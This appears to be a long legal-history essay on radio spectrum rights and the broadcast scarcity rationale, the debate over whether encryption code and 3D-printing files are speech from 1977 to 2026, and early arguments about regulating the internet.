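The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that Congress had misunderstood the problem. Two stations on one channel interfere with each other, just as one person growing wheat on a piece of land would interfere with another parking cars on it. The law prevents this by giving someone exclusive use of the land, and people bid for that right without a federal commission choosing the farmers. Coase thought frequencies could work the same way. In a passage reproduced in the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023), he listed the police, taxi firms, oil companies and film studios among the possible users of one frequency, and thought a price was especially helpful with so many different uses.

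Coase separated two tasks that Congress had joined: defining what a right to a frequency includes and deciding who gets it. Defining the right is what ends interference, and officials can then assign it by hearing, lottery, or sale. In a sentence quoted by The American Interest's *Free the Spectrum* (2017), he left the balance between regulation and market transactions to practical experience.

Hazlett showed that senators had spent hours discussing the sale of stations, contrary to Coase's belief that lawmakers had never seriously considered prices. Senator James Couzens of Michigan was shocked that anyone who bought a station's apparatus also got its channel. In Hazlett's account, Congress understood property rights but rejected them because licensing protected established stations from newcomers and gave politicians influence over a powerful medium whose licenses were valuable and free.

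Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, accept that Congress knew about the alternative but doubt that selfishness explains the choice. Throughout the debates they find the fear that a few owners would control what Americans heard. In 1924 Hoover told Congress that no person or group should ever have the right to decide what reached the public. In 1926 Luther Johnson, a congressman from Texas, said that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, its opponents could start new ones, but if it bought the stations they could not, because the number of stations was limited.

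Speeches are weak evidence of motive, because a politician who wanted power over broadcasters would probably not have said so. The ban on foreign owners is better evidence for Moss and Fein, because established stations had no reason to want a rule that reduced the number of possible buyers. Charlotte Twight also disputed parts of Hazlett's history, in an article on what congressmen knew about the question. Hazlett replied in *Oak Leaves and the origins of the 1927 Radio Act* (1998) that her evidence supported him, and that the Chicago ruling had helped push Congress toward licensing. The ruling may well explain why Congress passed the December resolution so quickly, but it cannot explain the dislike of private rights, because Hoover had already urged Congress in 1924 to keep "possession of the ether in the public".

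Whether private rights would have worked is a separate question from what Congress intended. Jackson (2023), in *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s*, argues that economists have imagined such rights with modern radio in mind, although most of today's frequencies behave quite differently from those used in the 1920s and the equipment of the time was poor. He concludes that private rights would have increased service in cities but substantially reduced it in the countryside, leaving listeners as a whole worse off. The physics makes this believable. A farmer far from any city depended on a powerful distant station, and needed its channel to be quiet for hundreds of miles around. The owner of a small station in another city on the same channel would gain local listeners and lose nothing when its signal caused a whistle on the farmer's radio. In principle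 the distant station could have paid the small one to keep silent, but it would have had to make the same deal with every station on its channel across several states.

Another difficulty is that the protection WGN won in the Chicago order would not have left room for every station. Hoover's 70 or so channels were ten kilohertz apart. If every station had won the same 50 kilohertz of separation, only about fourteen could have broadcast at once in one city, and the Chicago area had more than forty. The rest would have had to share hours, sell out or close, and the earliest stations would have had the strongest claims. Judges might have adjusted the rule as cases accumulated, but this was never tested, because Wilson's order bound only the parties to one lawsuit in one county and Congress acted within weeks.

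Later evidence is more favorable to Coase. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett 1998) describes how the government gave out licenses. Until the 1980s, officials compared rival applicants in hearings and chose the one they thought would best serve the public. They then had more than 1,400 mobile telephone licenses to assign and held lotteries for most of them. The lotteries drew nearly 400,000 applications, many from firms that existed only on paper, and applicants probably wasted between $500 million and $1 billion on applying. Winners could resell their licenses, so a market set the final price anyway, but the Treasury received none of the money.

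Congress allowed auctions in 1993. The FCC opened the first sale on July 25, 1994 and raised $617 million from ten licenses within five days. By April 1996, total sales had passed $20 billion. Congress at first excluded radio and television from the auctions, but added new commercial stations in 1997. Regulators have also let many license holders choose which service to offer. *Governing complex externalities* (Hazlett, Palida and Weiss, 2023) describes this change as a move toward a market. The harm done by the older method is hard to measure, but an opinion article in *Reason* (2024) blames it for holding back FM radio for decades and mobile telephones until the 1980s.

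These sales differ from the system that WGN won in court because the FCC still draws the boundaries of each license, sets the technical limits and punishes intruders. Some uses of radio also need no exclusive owner. Wi-Fi devices share frequencies without individual licenses because they transmit at low power and wait for a gap before sending. The computer scientist David Reed goes further, arguing in *Why spectrum is not property* (2001) that what engineers now know about radio contradicts the whole comparison with land.

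The assignment argument held up in law, since broadcasters still need a license that describes their frequency and power. On the facts it was half right. Powerful stations on the same channel still ruin each other's reception, as they did in the months after July 1926, when nobody could exclude anyone. But the argument was wrong that officials must pick the user, since Hoover's own department had let buyers and sellers do it for three years. Jackson's point about rural listeners is the best reason to think that public planning did some good in the 1920s, but it depends on the equipment and frequencies of that decade.

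### From too few frequencies to supervised speech

Officials supervised radio programs before the Supreme Court gave them a legal rationale for doing so. In 1931 the Federal Radio Commission refused to renew the license of a Los Angeles station on which the preacher Robert Shuler attacked judges, city officials and other religions. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 1932. The judges reasoned that Shuler could still say or print what he liked and had lost only the use of a public channel.

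The Supreme Court set out the scarcity theory in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). After finding that the national networks bound local stations with restrictive contracts, the FCC refused to license stations that signed them. NBC argued that this violated the First Amendment. Justice Felix Frankfurter answered that radio had "a fixed natural limitation" on the number of stations and was "not available to all", so the government could choose among applicants. He concluded that refusing a license on public-interest grounds did not deny anyone free speech. Coase read the opinion as a simple mistake about scarcity. Moss and Fein point out that Frankfurter was equally worried about monopoly. He imagined a town with room for two stations where one man obtained both licenses and broadcast the same program on each. The rules in this case, however, governed contracts and ownership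 rather than what stations could say.

*Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969) concerned what stations said. The FCC's fairness doctrine required stations to cover controversial public issues, present opposing views, and let people who were personally attacked on air reply. In 1964 a radio preacher, Billy James Hargis, attacked the journalist Fred Cook on WGCB, a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania. Cook asked for time to reply, but the station refused to give it free. The FCC ordered the station to give Cook free time, and the Supreme Court upheld the order without dissent.

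The Court reasoned that if a hundred people want to broadcast and only ten frequencies exist, ninety must stay off the air, so nobody can claim a right to a frequency the way everybody can claim a right to print. It concluded that a license holder spoke partly on behalf of those the government had excluded, and that the right of viewers and listeners was "paramount". The justices said they would reconsider if experience showed that such rules reduced the amount and quality of coverage.

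Five years later the Court considered nearly the same rule for newspapers. A Florida law gave candidates the right to a printed reply when a newspaper attacked them. The *Miami Herald* refused to print one by Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the state legislature. His lawyers argued that a few large companies now controlled the press and that hardly anyone could afford to start a rival. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Court described this concern at length but struck the law down, because the choice of what to print belongs to editors. The Court did not mention *Red Lion*. Competing with a local monopoly newspaper was harder than competing with most radio stations, so the difference between the two cases had to rest entirely on the physical cause of radio's scarcity.

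Coase had already attacked that explanation. Almost everything people use is limited in amount, including paper, ink and printing presses, and the usual way to share out limited things is to charge for them. He compared broadcast licensing to a federal commission that chose who might publish a newspaper in each American town. Moss and Fein answer that prices solve only scarcity in the economist's sense, where demand exceeds supply. A market in votes would balance supply and demand and still be a disaster for democracy. Congress was worried about having too few independent voices, and an auction could make that worse.

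Their answer is the best defense of special treatment for radio, but it supports some rules better than others. A limit on how many stations one company may own directly addresses the fear of too few voices, as did the contract rules of 1943. An order to broadcast a particular reply does not change the number of owners, and it gives officials a say in what each one broadcasts. Scarcity explains why somebody must choose the speakers, but it does not follow that the same body should judge what they say. Some of the scarcity was also artificial. Hazlett notes that the FCC deliberately kept the number of stations far below what was technically possible.

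Judges and officials gradually came to agree with part of this. In 1984 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on editorials by public stations and remarked that it would not revise its approach to broadcasting without a signal from Congress or the FCC. Two years later a federal appeals court in Washington wrote that it saw no real difference between the scarcity of frequencies and that of other goods, although it had to follow *Red Lion*. In 1987 the FCC gave such a signal by abolishing the fairness doctrine. It reasoned that stations had multiplied since the 1940s and that the rule made broadcasters avoid controversy, since anyone who aired one view might have to give away time for another. Congress had passed a bill that year to make the doctrine law, but President Reagan vetoed it. An appeals court upheld the repeal in 1989.

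The Supreme Court has not reconsidered *Red Lion*, but it has refused to extend the scarcity rationale to other media. In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), cable companies challenged a law that required them to carry local television stations. The government argued that the law should receive the same lenient review as broadcasting rules because cable markets had failed in a similar way. The Court replied that the special rule for broadcasting rested on the physical limits of the airwaves. Signals in separate cables do not interfere with one another, and a cable can carry many channels. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny instead and upheld the law under that standard in 1997. That same year, it declined to treat the internet like broadcasting.

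The justices also gave reasons besides scarcity for treating radio differently. When the FCC reprimanded a station in the 1970s for an afternoon broadcast of George Carlin's monologue on obscene words, the Court upheld the agency because radio enters the home and children can easily hear it. Those reasons would apply however many stations there were, but they concern indecency rather than political balance.

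### The ABC licenses

The argument about balance returned under Brendan Carr, who became chairman of the FCC in January 2025 and relied on rules that had survived the 1987 repeal. One, an FCC policy against "news distortion," forbids stations to falsify news deliberately. In January 2025 the agency reopened complaints under this policy against an ABC station, over the network's moderation of a debate between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, and a CBS station, over the editing of an interview with Harris. Another, the equal-time statute, requires a station that gives air time to one candidate to offer the same to the others, except in genuine news interviews. In 2026 the FCC questioned whether ABC's talk show *The View* deserved the exception. After the agency required ABC to show that the program qualified, *The View* stopped featuring candidates from competitive races in that year's elections,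 according to a July report quoted in TechFreedom's *TF Opposition to Petitions to Deny ABC Renewal* (2026). The *Red Lion* Court had said that such a reduction in coverage would make it reconsider.

On April 28, 2026, the FCC ordered the eight television stations that ABC owns to apply early for license renewal. The renewals were not due until 2028 at the earliest, according to Commander (2026), in *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*. Before that week, the agency had not made such a demand in more than fifty years, according to ABC's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). The day before the order, President Trump had called for ABC to fire the comedian Jimmy Kimmel over a joke. Carr later told a reporter, "If you didn't take us seriously, now you should." ABC and its parent company, Disney, sued in August.

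In its *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss, Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Relief* (2026), the FCC argued that the review had nothing to do with programs. It said it had been investigating Disney for discrimination in hiring since March 2025, had received an inadequate answer on April 21, and wanted a public proceeding to get more information. It said Carr's remark referred to that investigation, and pointed out that the investigation began before he had commented on *The View* or Kimmel. It also quoted *Red Lion* and the 1943 *NBC* case for the rule that nobody has a First Amendment right to a license. The argument about timing is weaker than it looks, because in September 2024, the day after the debate, Trump had demanded that ABC lose its license.

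TechFreedom, a think tank that took ABC's side, observed that the outside groups asking the FCC to refuse renewal wrote mostly about ABC's opinions. One of their petitions did not mention employment at all. TechFreedom also relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a social media case in which the Supreme Court wrote that it was "no job for government" to decide the right balance of private expression. The Court did not discuss *Red Lion* in that case, so the older ruling still stands, although the newer one seems to reject its purpose.

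On November 25, 2026, Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington blocked the review until the case is decided. ABC claimed retaliation, so it had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government had done something likely to deter an ordinary broadcaster from speaking again, and that the government did so because of the speech. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that the judge counted eleven calls by Trump in two years for the network to lose its licenses. She thought the threat alone was enough to silence a broadcaster, since a station cannot operate without its license. *Reason* reports that she accepted that the FCC may enforce the law but wrote that it may not punish license holders "for disfavored speech".

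The judge refused to issue a broader order against any informal pressure on ABC because the network had not specified what future threats it feared, according to Kunzelman and Bedayn in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*. An FCC spokesperson called the decision in ABC's favor "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law". ABC can win its retaliation claim even if the scarcity rationale is sound. *Red Lion* let the FCC require broadcasters to air additional views, but the Court warned that stopping a broadcaster from airing its own views would raise more serious questions.

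The scarcity rationale has survived in law only for broadcasting, and only in part. No court has overruled *Red Lion*, and government lawyers still cite it, but the doctrine it upheld has been gone since 1987. The rationale was partly true when Congress adopted it in 1927, because a speaker without a station had no other way to reach a national audience at once. Even then, the shortage could justify limits on ownership more easily than supervision of programs. The rationale is no longer true. The Federalist Society's *Expression over Radio Waves Is Not Exempt from the First Amendment* points out that Wi-Fi is as open to interference as television, yet nobody proposes to regulate the content it carries. When ABC wanted to avoid trouble over Kimmel's interview with a Senate candidate from Texas, it kept the interview off the air and put it on YouTube, where no license was at stake.

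## Encryption: whether code is speech, 1977 to 2026

Encryption software scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Until 2000 the United States restricted its export much as it restricted weapons, and a programmer usually needed a license to send such software abroad or post it where foreigners could download it. The government requires licenses for broadcasters because their signals interfere with one another, but it needed a different reason to require them for programs, which do not interfere.

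Officials made the novelty argument. They accepted that people write programs in a kind of language, but argued that a program is not speech because it can also run a machine. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, and Peter Junger, a law professor, each sued for the right to publish encryption programs. They made the continuity argument that a program is a piece of writing. Some of their supporters went further and claimed that all code is protected speech.

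### What the government feared

An encryption program combines a readable message with a secret value called a key. In a toy version, the sender turns each letter into its number in the alphabet and adds a number from the key. With a key number of 5, an H (the eighth letter) becomes 13. A receiver who knows the key subtracts 5 to recover the H, but an eavesdropper cannot tell which letter the 13 stands for. Real programs use much more complicated procedures and keys too long for anyone to guess.

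For most of its history, cryptography belonged to governments and armies. In the appeals court opinion *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Fletcher (1999) dates the growth of civilian research to the previous twenty years, when mathematicians made large advances and computer networks created a demand for secure messages. American intelligence agencies relied on reading foreign messages. A State Department official told the court that the spread of encryption would help foreign armies and drug smugglers hide their plans.

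The Department therefore put cryptographic software on its list of munitions. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, recommended controlling such software "solely on the basis of what it does", regardless of any ideas its author wanted to convey.

### The quarrel over academic papers

The first dispute was about published mathematics. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a method by which two people who have never met can agree on a secret key over an open line. Other academics began to build on it. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published much of this work. He warned that researchers who presented cryptography papers at its meetings might be breaking the arms export rules. The agency said he had acted on his own.

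Hellman spoke anyway at a symposium at Cornell University that October. On the advice of Stanford's lawyer, he presented two students' papers himself while they stood beside him, because a tenured professor could better withstand prosecution.

Frank Press, the president's science adviser, asked the Justice Department about the law. In May 1978 John Harmon, the head of its Office of Legal Counsel, replied that the rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required scientists outside government to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas. He thought a system of review might be valid if it had precise standards and a prompt decision by a judge. That year a federal appeals court read the export rules on technical information narrowly, and in 1984 the State Department adopted that reading. Academic papers were then fairly safe, but the State Department still required licenses for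 programs.

### The book and the disk

When Philip Karn asked to export *Applied Cryptography* and a disk of the programs printed in it, the Department exempted the book as "technical data" in the public domain. It did not count cryptographic software as technical data, so it treated the disk as equipment even though the disk contained the same code. Karn appealed twice within the Department, lost both appeals, the second in June 1995, and sued that September.

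Karn argued that the disk was speech because anyone who knew the programming language could read the code on a screen, and because the disk contained the programmer's comments, which a computer ignores and only a human reader can use. The government pointed to Karn's own application, which described the disk as meant for people who wanted to build encryption into their software. People who only wanted to read the code could buy the book.

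Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the code and the comments, and asked whether the export rule was still valid. Karn wanted strict scrutiny because he considered the disk pure speech. Richey answered that the choice of test depends on the government's reason for a rule, whatever form the speech takes. The government wanted to keep encryption away from foreign intelligence targets and did not object to the ideas on the disk, so he applied a version of intermediate scrutiny from a 1968 case about draft-card burning.

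Karn did not dispute the government's power to control exports, or its evidence that intercepting foreign messages was essential to national security. Richey would not review the president's foreign policy, so he rejected Karn's argument that the programs were already available abroad. He also found the rule narrow enough, because Karn could still spread information about cryptography in any form except machine-readable code.

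Judge Richey assumed that the First Amendment covered Karn's code but ruled that it didn't protect the disk from restriction. He treated the code's function as a reason for restricting the disk, which is a much more modest argument than claiming that function takes code out of the category of speech. Even this argument was weak on the facts. Richey acknowledged that a reader could type or scan the code in the book, though this took longer than using the disk. A foreign intelligence service could easily spare the time, so the rule mainly hindered people who were unwilling to.

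An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 without ruling on Richey's reasoning, because President Clinton had meanwhile moved oversight of nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department.

### A program exported as books

Phil Zimmermann's program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) showed how little the distinction between code on paper and code on disk could accomplish. Zimmermann released it free in 1991, and it soon appeared on computers abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

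In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the code of a new version of PGP in twelve volumes, more than 6,000 pages, and shipped them to Europe. Over seventy volunteers spent more than a thousand hours scanning the pages and correcting the errors, and produced a working program that anyone in the world could download. This was legal, although the Commerce Department had reserved the right in its December 1996 rules to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, which would have meant requiring licenses to export some books.

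### Bernstein's four pages

Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, an encryption program built around a one-way hash function. Such a function turns any input into a short scrambled output, and nobody can recover the input from it. Programmers used hash functions to check whether a file had changed, and the export rules did not control them. Snuffle used the output to encrypt a message one character at a time. Bernstein wanted to show that the rules made no sense, because anyone could make an encryption system from an uncontrolled hash function. His code took up fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until somebody added a hash function.

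Daniel Bernstein explained his encryption program, Snuffle, in an academic paper, in source code, and in English instructions that restated the code. The State Department told him all three needed an export license. It exempted the paper in June 1995, after he had sued. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled for him against the State Department. In 1997 she ruled for him again, this time against the Commerce Department, whose rules counted posting an encryption program online as an export unless the author took precautions against foreign downloads.

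In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her ruling by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher first considered whether the First Amendment covers source code. A computer cannot run source code until another program has translated it into object code, and programmers write source code partly for one another to read. She cited an example from Harold Abelson, a computer scientist at MIT. The definition of a square root does not explain how to find one, but an ancient method does: guess, divide the number by the guess, average the guess and the result, and repeat. For the square root of 10, a first guess of 3 gives 3.17 and then 3.162, which is correct to three decimal places. A few lines of code can state this method exactly. Cryptographers testified that they used code in this way, and the government offered no contrary evidence.

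The government replied that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without conveying anything to the user. Fletcher thought the government had overlooked that source code must first be translated into object code. She also objected that if a little "direct functionality" were enough to remove constitutional protection, the government could censor speech as soon as computers obeyed spoken commands.

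Fletcher then held that the export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials could refuse a license whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had ninety days to decide, but they could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and a rejected applicant could not go to court. Harmon had described defects of this kind in 1978. Fletcher emphasized that much software was surely not expressive, and she left the status of object code open.

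Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He regarded source code as a tool for building an encryption machine, and thought most people who obtained it wanted to encrypt their messages, not read the code. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own work, but would not have struck them down for everybody. Nelson was probably right about most users of a finished program such as PGP. His argument was weaker for Snuffle, which did not work as it stood.

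Chief Judge Hug withdrew the opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* in September 1999, after the court's judges had voted to rehear the case. The opinion has not been binding law since.

### The rules change before the courts finish

The rehearing never took place. On January 14, 2000, the Commerce Department issued new rules that let companies export almost any encryption software to nongovernment users in nearly every country. Programmers could post source code online if they told the government where to find it, a requirement the government said helped it know what encryption it might encounter. Bernstein challenged what remained of the rules, but in 2003 Judge Patel dismissed the case and invited him to return if the government made a concrete threat against him. The government had given up most of its licensing system before any appeals court made a final ruling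 on whether the system was constitutional.

Junger's appeal was still pending. He taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio, and wanted to put encryption code on the course website to show students how computers work. In the 1998 ruling against him, Judge James Gwin conceded that programmers sometimes exchange ideas in code. But he said code differs from a recipe, which instructs a cook, because source code "actually performs the function it describes". That was inaccurate because, as Fletcher later explained, source code does nothing until someone translates and runs it.

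The Sixth Circuit reversed Gwin's decision in *Junger v. Daley* on April 4, 2000. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They concluded that the First Amendment covers source code because programmers can use it to share what they know about their field. This applied to all source code, whether or not anyone used it to communicate. Function mattered only when a judge applied intermediate scrutiny to decide how far the government could restrict code. Although the court called code "protected", it decided only the question of coverage. It sent the question of protection back to the trial court, along with whether Junger could still challenge the rules after the January amendment.

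Fromer (2001), in *Constitutional Law--Free Speech Clause--Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech*, considered this category too broad. She compared code to a recipe that may instruct either a person or a machine. Students read the code a teacher posts for a class, but nobody reads the code a website sends for a browser to run at once. She proposed using the test for symbolic acts such as displaying an altered flag, which asks whether the speaker means to convey a message and whether the audience is likely to understand it. She thought Junger would have passed because people who only wanted to encrypt messages could download a ready-made program, so most visitors to his page would have come to read the code.

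### Code that unlocked DVDs

The next case began when Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, posted a program that unlocked DVDs, which film studios encrypted to prevent copying. He posted it in both source code and object code. The studios sued under the 1998 federal law against tools for breaking digital locks, and Corley lost in 2001 before the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York and neighboring states.

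Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, summarizes the Corley ruling according to who receives the communication. The First Amendment never applies when a programmer gives instructions to a computer, and it sometimes applies when a program addresses its user. The court presumed that it applies when one programmer shows code to another, even object code, because a trained person can learn something from it. The First Amendment therefore covered Corley's posting. But the 1998 law applied to his program only because the program could unlock DVDs, and the court did not regard that ability as speech. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law.

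Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in 2000, in *Are We Overprotecting Code?*, that courts gave too much weight to the fact that code can convey information, since almost any act can. Robbing a bank can teach someone how to rob a bank, and kicking a person in the shins conveys the idea of kicking, but nobody has a First Amendment right to do either.

This is a good objection to *Junger*, where the court relied on what source code can express. It is weaker against Fletcher's opinion, which relied on evidence of how cryptographers used code. The comparison with a kick is also imperfect, because a kick does its harm at once, while a published program does nothing until somebody runs it. The Second Circuit played down that difference, reasoning that a moment's human action does not turn a working program into speech. That is persuasive when the user only has to click, but less so when he must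 find missing parts, translate the code and adapt it to his own machine, as anyone who wanted to use Snuffle had to do.

### Files for printing a gun

For the next quarter-century, lawyers often cited the three appeals rulings together to argue that code is speech. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, held that the rulings do not support that claim.

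Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for making gun parts with a 3D printer, including one for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol without a serial number. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue if the company kept publishing such files for use by state residents. That November the legislature made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part, unless the recipient is a licensed manufacturer. The company now screens out unlicensed New Jersey residents. Supporters of such laws make a novelty argument. According to Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, gun laws need "to evolve to keep up with technological changes".

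The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, claimed that all computer code is protected speech. Judge Cheryl Krause, writing for a unanimous court, held that the First Amendment can cover code but that courts cannot assume it does. Whoever invokes the Amendment must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Code with "no expressive purpose, use, or intent" is not covered, so the government need not justify restricting it under any First Amendment test.

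Krause found that the older cases disagreed. Fletcher looked at how people in one field used source code. The Sixth Circuit, in *Junger*, treated the mere possibility of expression as enough for protection. The Second Circuit asked who was communicating with whom, and held that the First Amendment does not protect some communication through code. Krause's reading is fair, and it leaves only *Junger* to support anything like the company's claim, and only for source code.

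She then rejected *Junger*'s comparison with a musical score. Playing or composing music is always expressive, she wrote, whereas code can carry out a task that expresses nothing, which a written score cannot do by itself. The contrast holds for paper scores, but a player-piano roll, like code, can operate a machine without anyone reading it. The roll differs from a program that controls a gun-making printer because it produces music rather than a weapon. Krause's argument is therefore stronger as a point about what code does than as a point about how code differs from musical notation.

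Krause gave examples of why a blanket rule would fail. Legislators can forbid people to distribute ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and a manufacturer can be liable when defective code in its product hurts someone. The company had also argued that its files were "information" and that the Supreme Court protects information. Krause answered that the cases it cited were decided on other grounds. In one, about a recorded telephone call, the Supreme Court had relied on the fact that the recording was handed over to let the recipient know what had been said. She thought the files were closer to aeronautical charts, which one appeals court had compared to a compass. That comparison gives her limited support, because the case was about whether a publisher was liable for errors in a book on mushrooms, and the court discussed charts only to explain why a book is different.

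Instead of a general rule, the Third Circuit listed facts for a judge to consider:

- the technical nature of the code, for example whether it is source code or object code;
- how its writer or user interacts with it;
- who is communicating through it, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine;
- whether its purpose is to perform a task, to express an idea, or both;
- what it communicates, if anything.

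The court did not say how much weight each has, and it did not apply them to the gun files because the company's complaint contained too little detail. The complaint listed file formats without saying which files could program a printer. One listed file was a text file about federal gun law, which the New Jersey statute does not forbid. The "files concerning" the Liberator might have been a history of the gun. The company also asserted that every file had technical, artistic and political value "in the abstract", without describing any message or reader. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add these facts, and it had declined.

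The decision therefore leaves open whether the First Amendment covers a design file for a gun. Engineers open such files to study and change a design, as they would a blueprint, and a complaint that described this might well pass the Third Circuit's test. Even then, the state could try to justify its law under one of the ordinary levels of scrutiny.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

On August 10, 2026, the company asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Part of its petition concerns whether the suit belongs in Texas or New Jersey. Its lawyers, Blackman and Flores, also argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that the Third Circuit considered function at the wrong stage of its speech analysis. The judges in *Junger* accepted that the First Amendment covered code and later considered its function as a reason for regulating it. The Third Circuit treated function as a reason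 to demand extra proof before applying the First Amendment at all. Blackman and Flores compare code to threats and incitement, which courts analyze as speech even though they also have practical effects.

The comparison only partly supports their argument, because a threat needs a listener and some code has no human audience. Courts also treat much ordinary talk as outside the First Amendment, such as an agreement between competitors to fix prices. Their practical objection is stronger. A plaintiff must now describe a file's technical nature, users and message in his first filing, before either side has had to produce evidence. Blackman and Flores report that a federal judge in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's list of factors two weeks after the ruling and refused temporary relief to another publisher because it had not provided such facts.

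They also cite a 2022 opinion in which the federal appeals court in Washington observed that every appeals court to consider the question had agreed that writing code is speech. But the government had conceded the point in that case, so the judges did not have to examine it.

New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition in *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), according to the Supreme Court's docket. The Court had scheduled the petition for discussion on October 9, but on September 24 it asked the state for a response. New Jersey filed its brief opposing review on November 25. At the beginning of December the Court had neither set a new date nor decided whether to take the case. The request suggests that at least one justice was interested, but the Court turns down most such petitions.

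### What became of the two claims

The claim that code is not speech because it performs a function supported a licensing system that lasted until 2000. The one court that upheld the treatment of Karn's disk did not adopt the claim, and judges in three appeals courts refused to apply it to code that people write for others to read. A narrower version succeeded in 2026, when the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Whether that version lasts may depend on the Supreme Court.

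The claim that a program can do what a printed page cannot was right, but the government was wrong to think that it could keep encryption from foreign enemies by controlling disks and downloads but not books. The difference between describing a procedure and supplying a tool has since narrowed, because AI models can write working programs from instructions in plain English. The export rules did harm that outlasted them. American companies had built deliberately weak encryption into products for foreign customers, and in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted it and that attackers could exploit this.

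The claim that all code is protected speech has never succeeded in court. The Sixth Circuit came closest to accepting it, but ruled only that the First Amendment covers source code, and Corley lost even though his code was covered. The claim is also factually wrong, because most code sent over the internet goes from machine to machine without anyone reading it, and an AI model's weights are even harder to describe as written for a reader. But every appeals court that has considered code written to explain something to other people, as Bernstein's and Junger's was, has treated it as speech.

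## The early internet: borders, speech, platforms and taxes, 1991 to 2026

The export rules that Daniel Bernstein challenged treated posting a program online as sending it abroad, because foreigners could download it. In the 1990s some people argued more broadly that no country could govern a network that crossed borders. Congress tried to apply the standards of radio to online speech, and gave companies that host other people's messages a protection that booksellers don't have. Internet shops relied on an old ruling about mail-order catalogs to avoid collecting sales tax.

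### The law of the horse

In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a conference of internet lawyers in Chicago that internet law was not a separate subject. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook 1996), he recalled a dean who was proud that his law school offered no course on horses. Many cases involve people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them, but he argued that a student who read only those cases would learn little about contracts or injuries. Even a future horse dealer would do better to study the general rules.

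Easterbrook also doubted that lawyers could foresee much about computers, and expected his own knowledge to be out of date within five years. Courts had not yet settled when researchers could photocopy journal articles, so he thought courts were not ready to design copyright rules for networks. He thought cheaper copying might call for more prosecutors, but not for a change in "legal substance".

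Easterbrook also made bolder proposals. He wanted clear property rights in domain names, perhaps sold at auction. At the time, names went to whoever asked first, so www.clinton96.org led to a satire of the president's campaign. He had identified a real gap, which Congress addressed in 1999 with a special statute against registering other people's trademarks as domain names in bad faith. The rule was new but built on an old principle. He was wrong to expect that China would follow the international consensus if it wanted access to the network, a mistake that supports his own warning about lawyers' predictions.

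Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who had been in the audience, published his answer three years later. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig 1999) argued that four things regulate behavior: law, social norms, prices and what he called architecture, the physical world as people find or build it. A wall, for example, stops a snoop without any statute. Online, software and hardware regulate behavior in the same way. A programmer can set the conditions for using a site by requiring a password or recording every page a visitor reads.

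Lessig's main example was the sale of pornography. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, so a law against selling to children is easy to obey. A website receives only a request from a computer, and in 1999 it could not easily tell whether the person was ten or forty. The law had depended on sellers being able to see their customers, which nobody had needed to write down. Lawmakers could change the law or push programmers to change the software.

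Lessig rejected the belief that the internet was by nature impossible to regulate. "Cyberspace has no nature", he wrote, since people had designed it and could design it differently. In the published introduction to *The Law of the Horse*, he denied that every specialized field would teach such a lesson. His point is a useful correction to Easterbrook's. General rules cover fraud by e-mail well enough, because it works much like fraud by post, but they fit badly where they rely on something that software has removed, such as a shopkeeper's ability to see the customer.

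### Could territorial law govern the net?

John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made the most famous claim that the internet lay beyond government. On February 8, 1996, President Clinton signed a telecommunications law that made indecent speech to minors online a crime. Barlow responded by e-mail from Davos, Switzerland, with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996), which told governments that they had "no sovereignty where we gather". He argued that internet users had never consented to government rule, and that legal ideas of property and identity depended on matter, which did not exist online. He also wrote that governments had no means of enforcement that users had reason to fear.

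Barlow conceded that governments would continue to rule people's bodies. This concession undermined much of his argument, because every user lives somewhere, and companies keep their staff, servers and money in particular countries.

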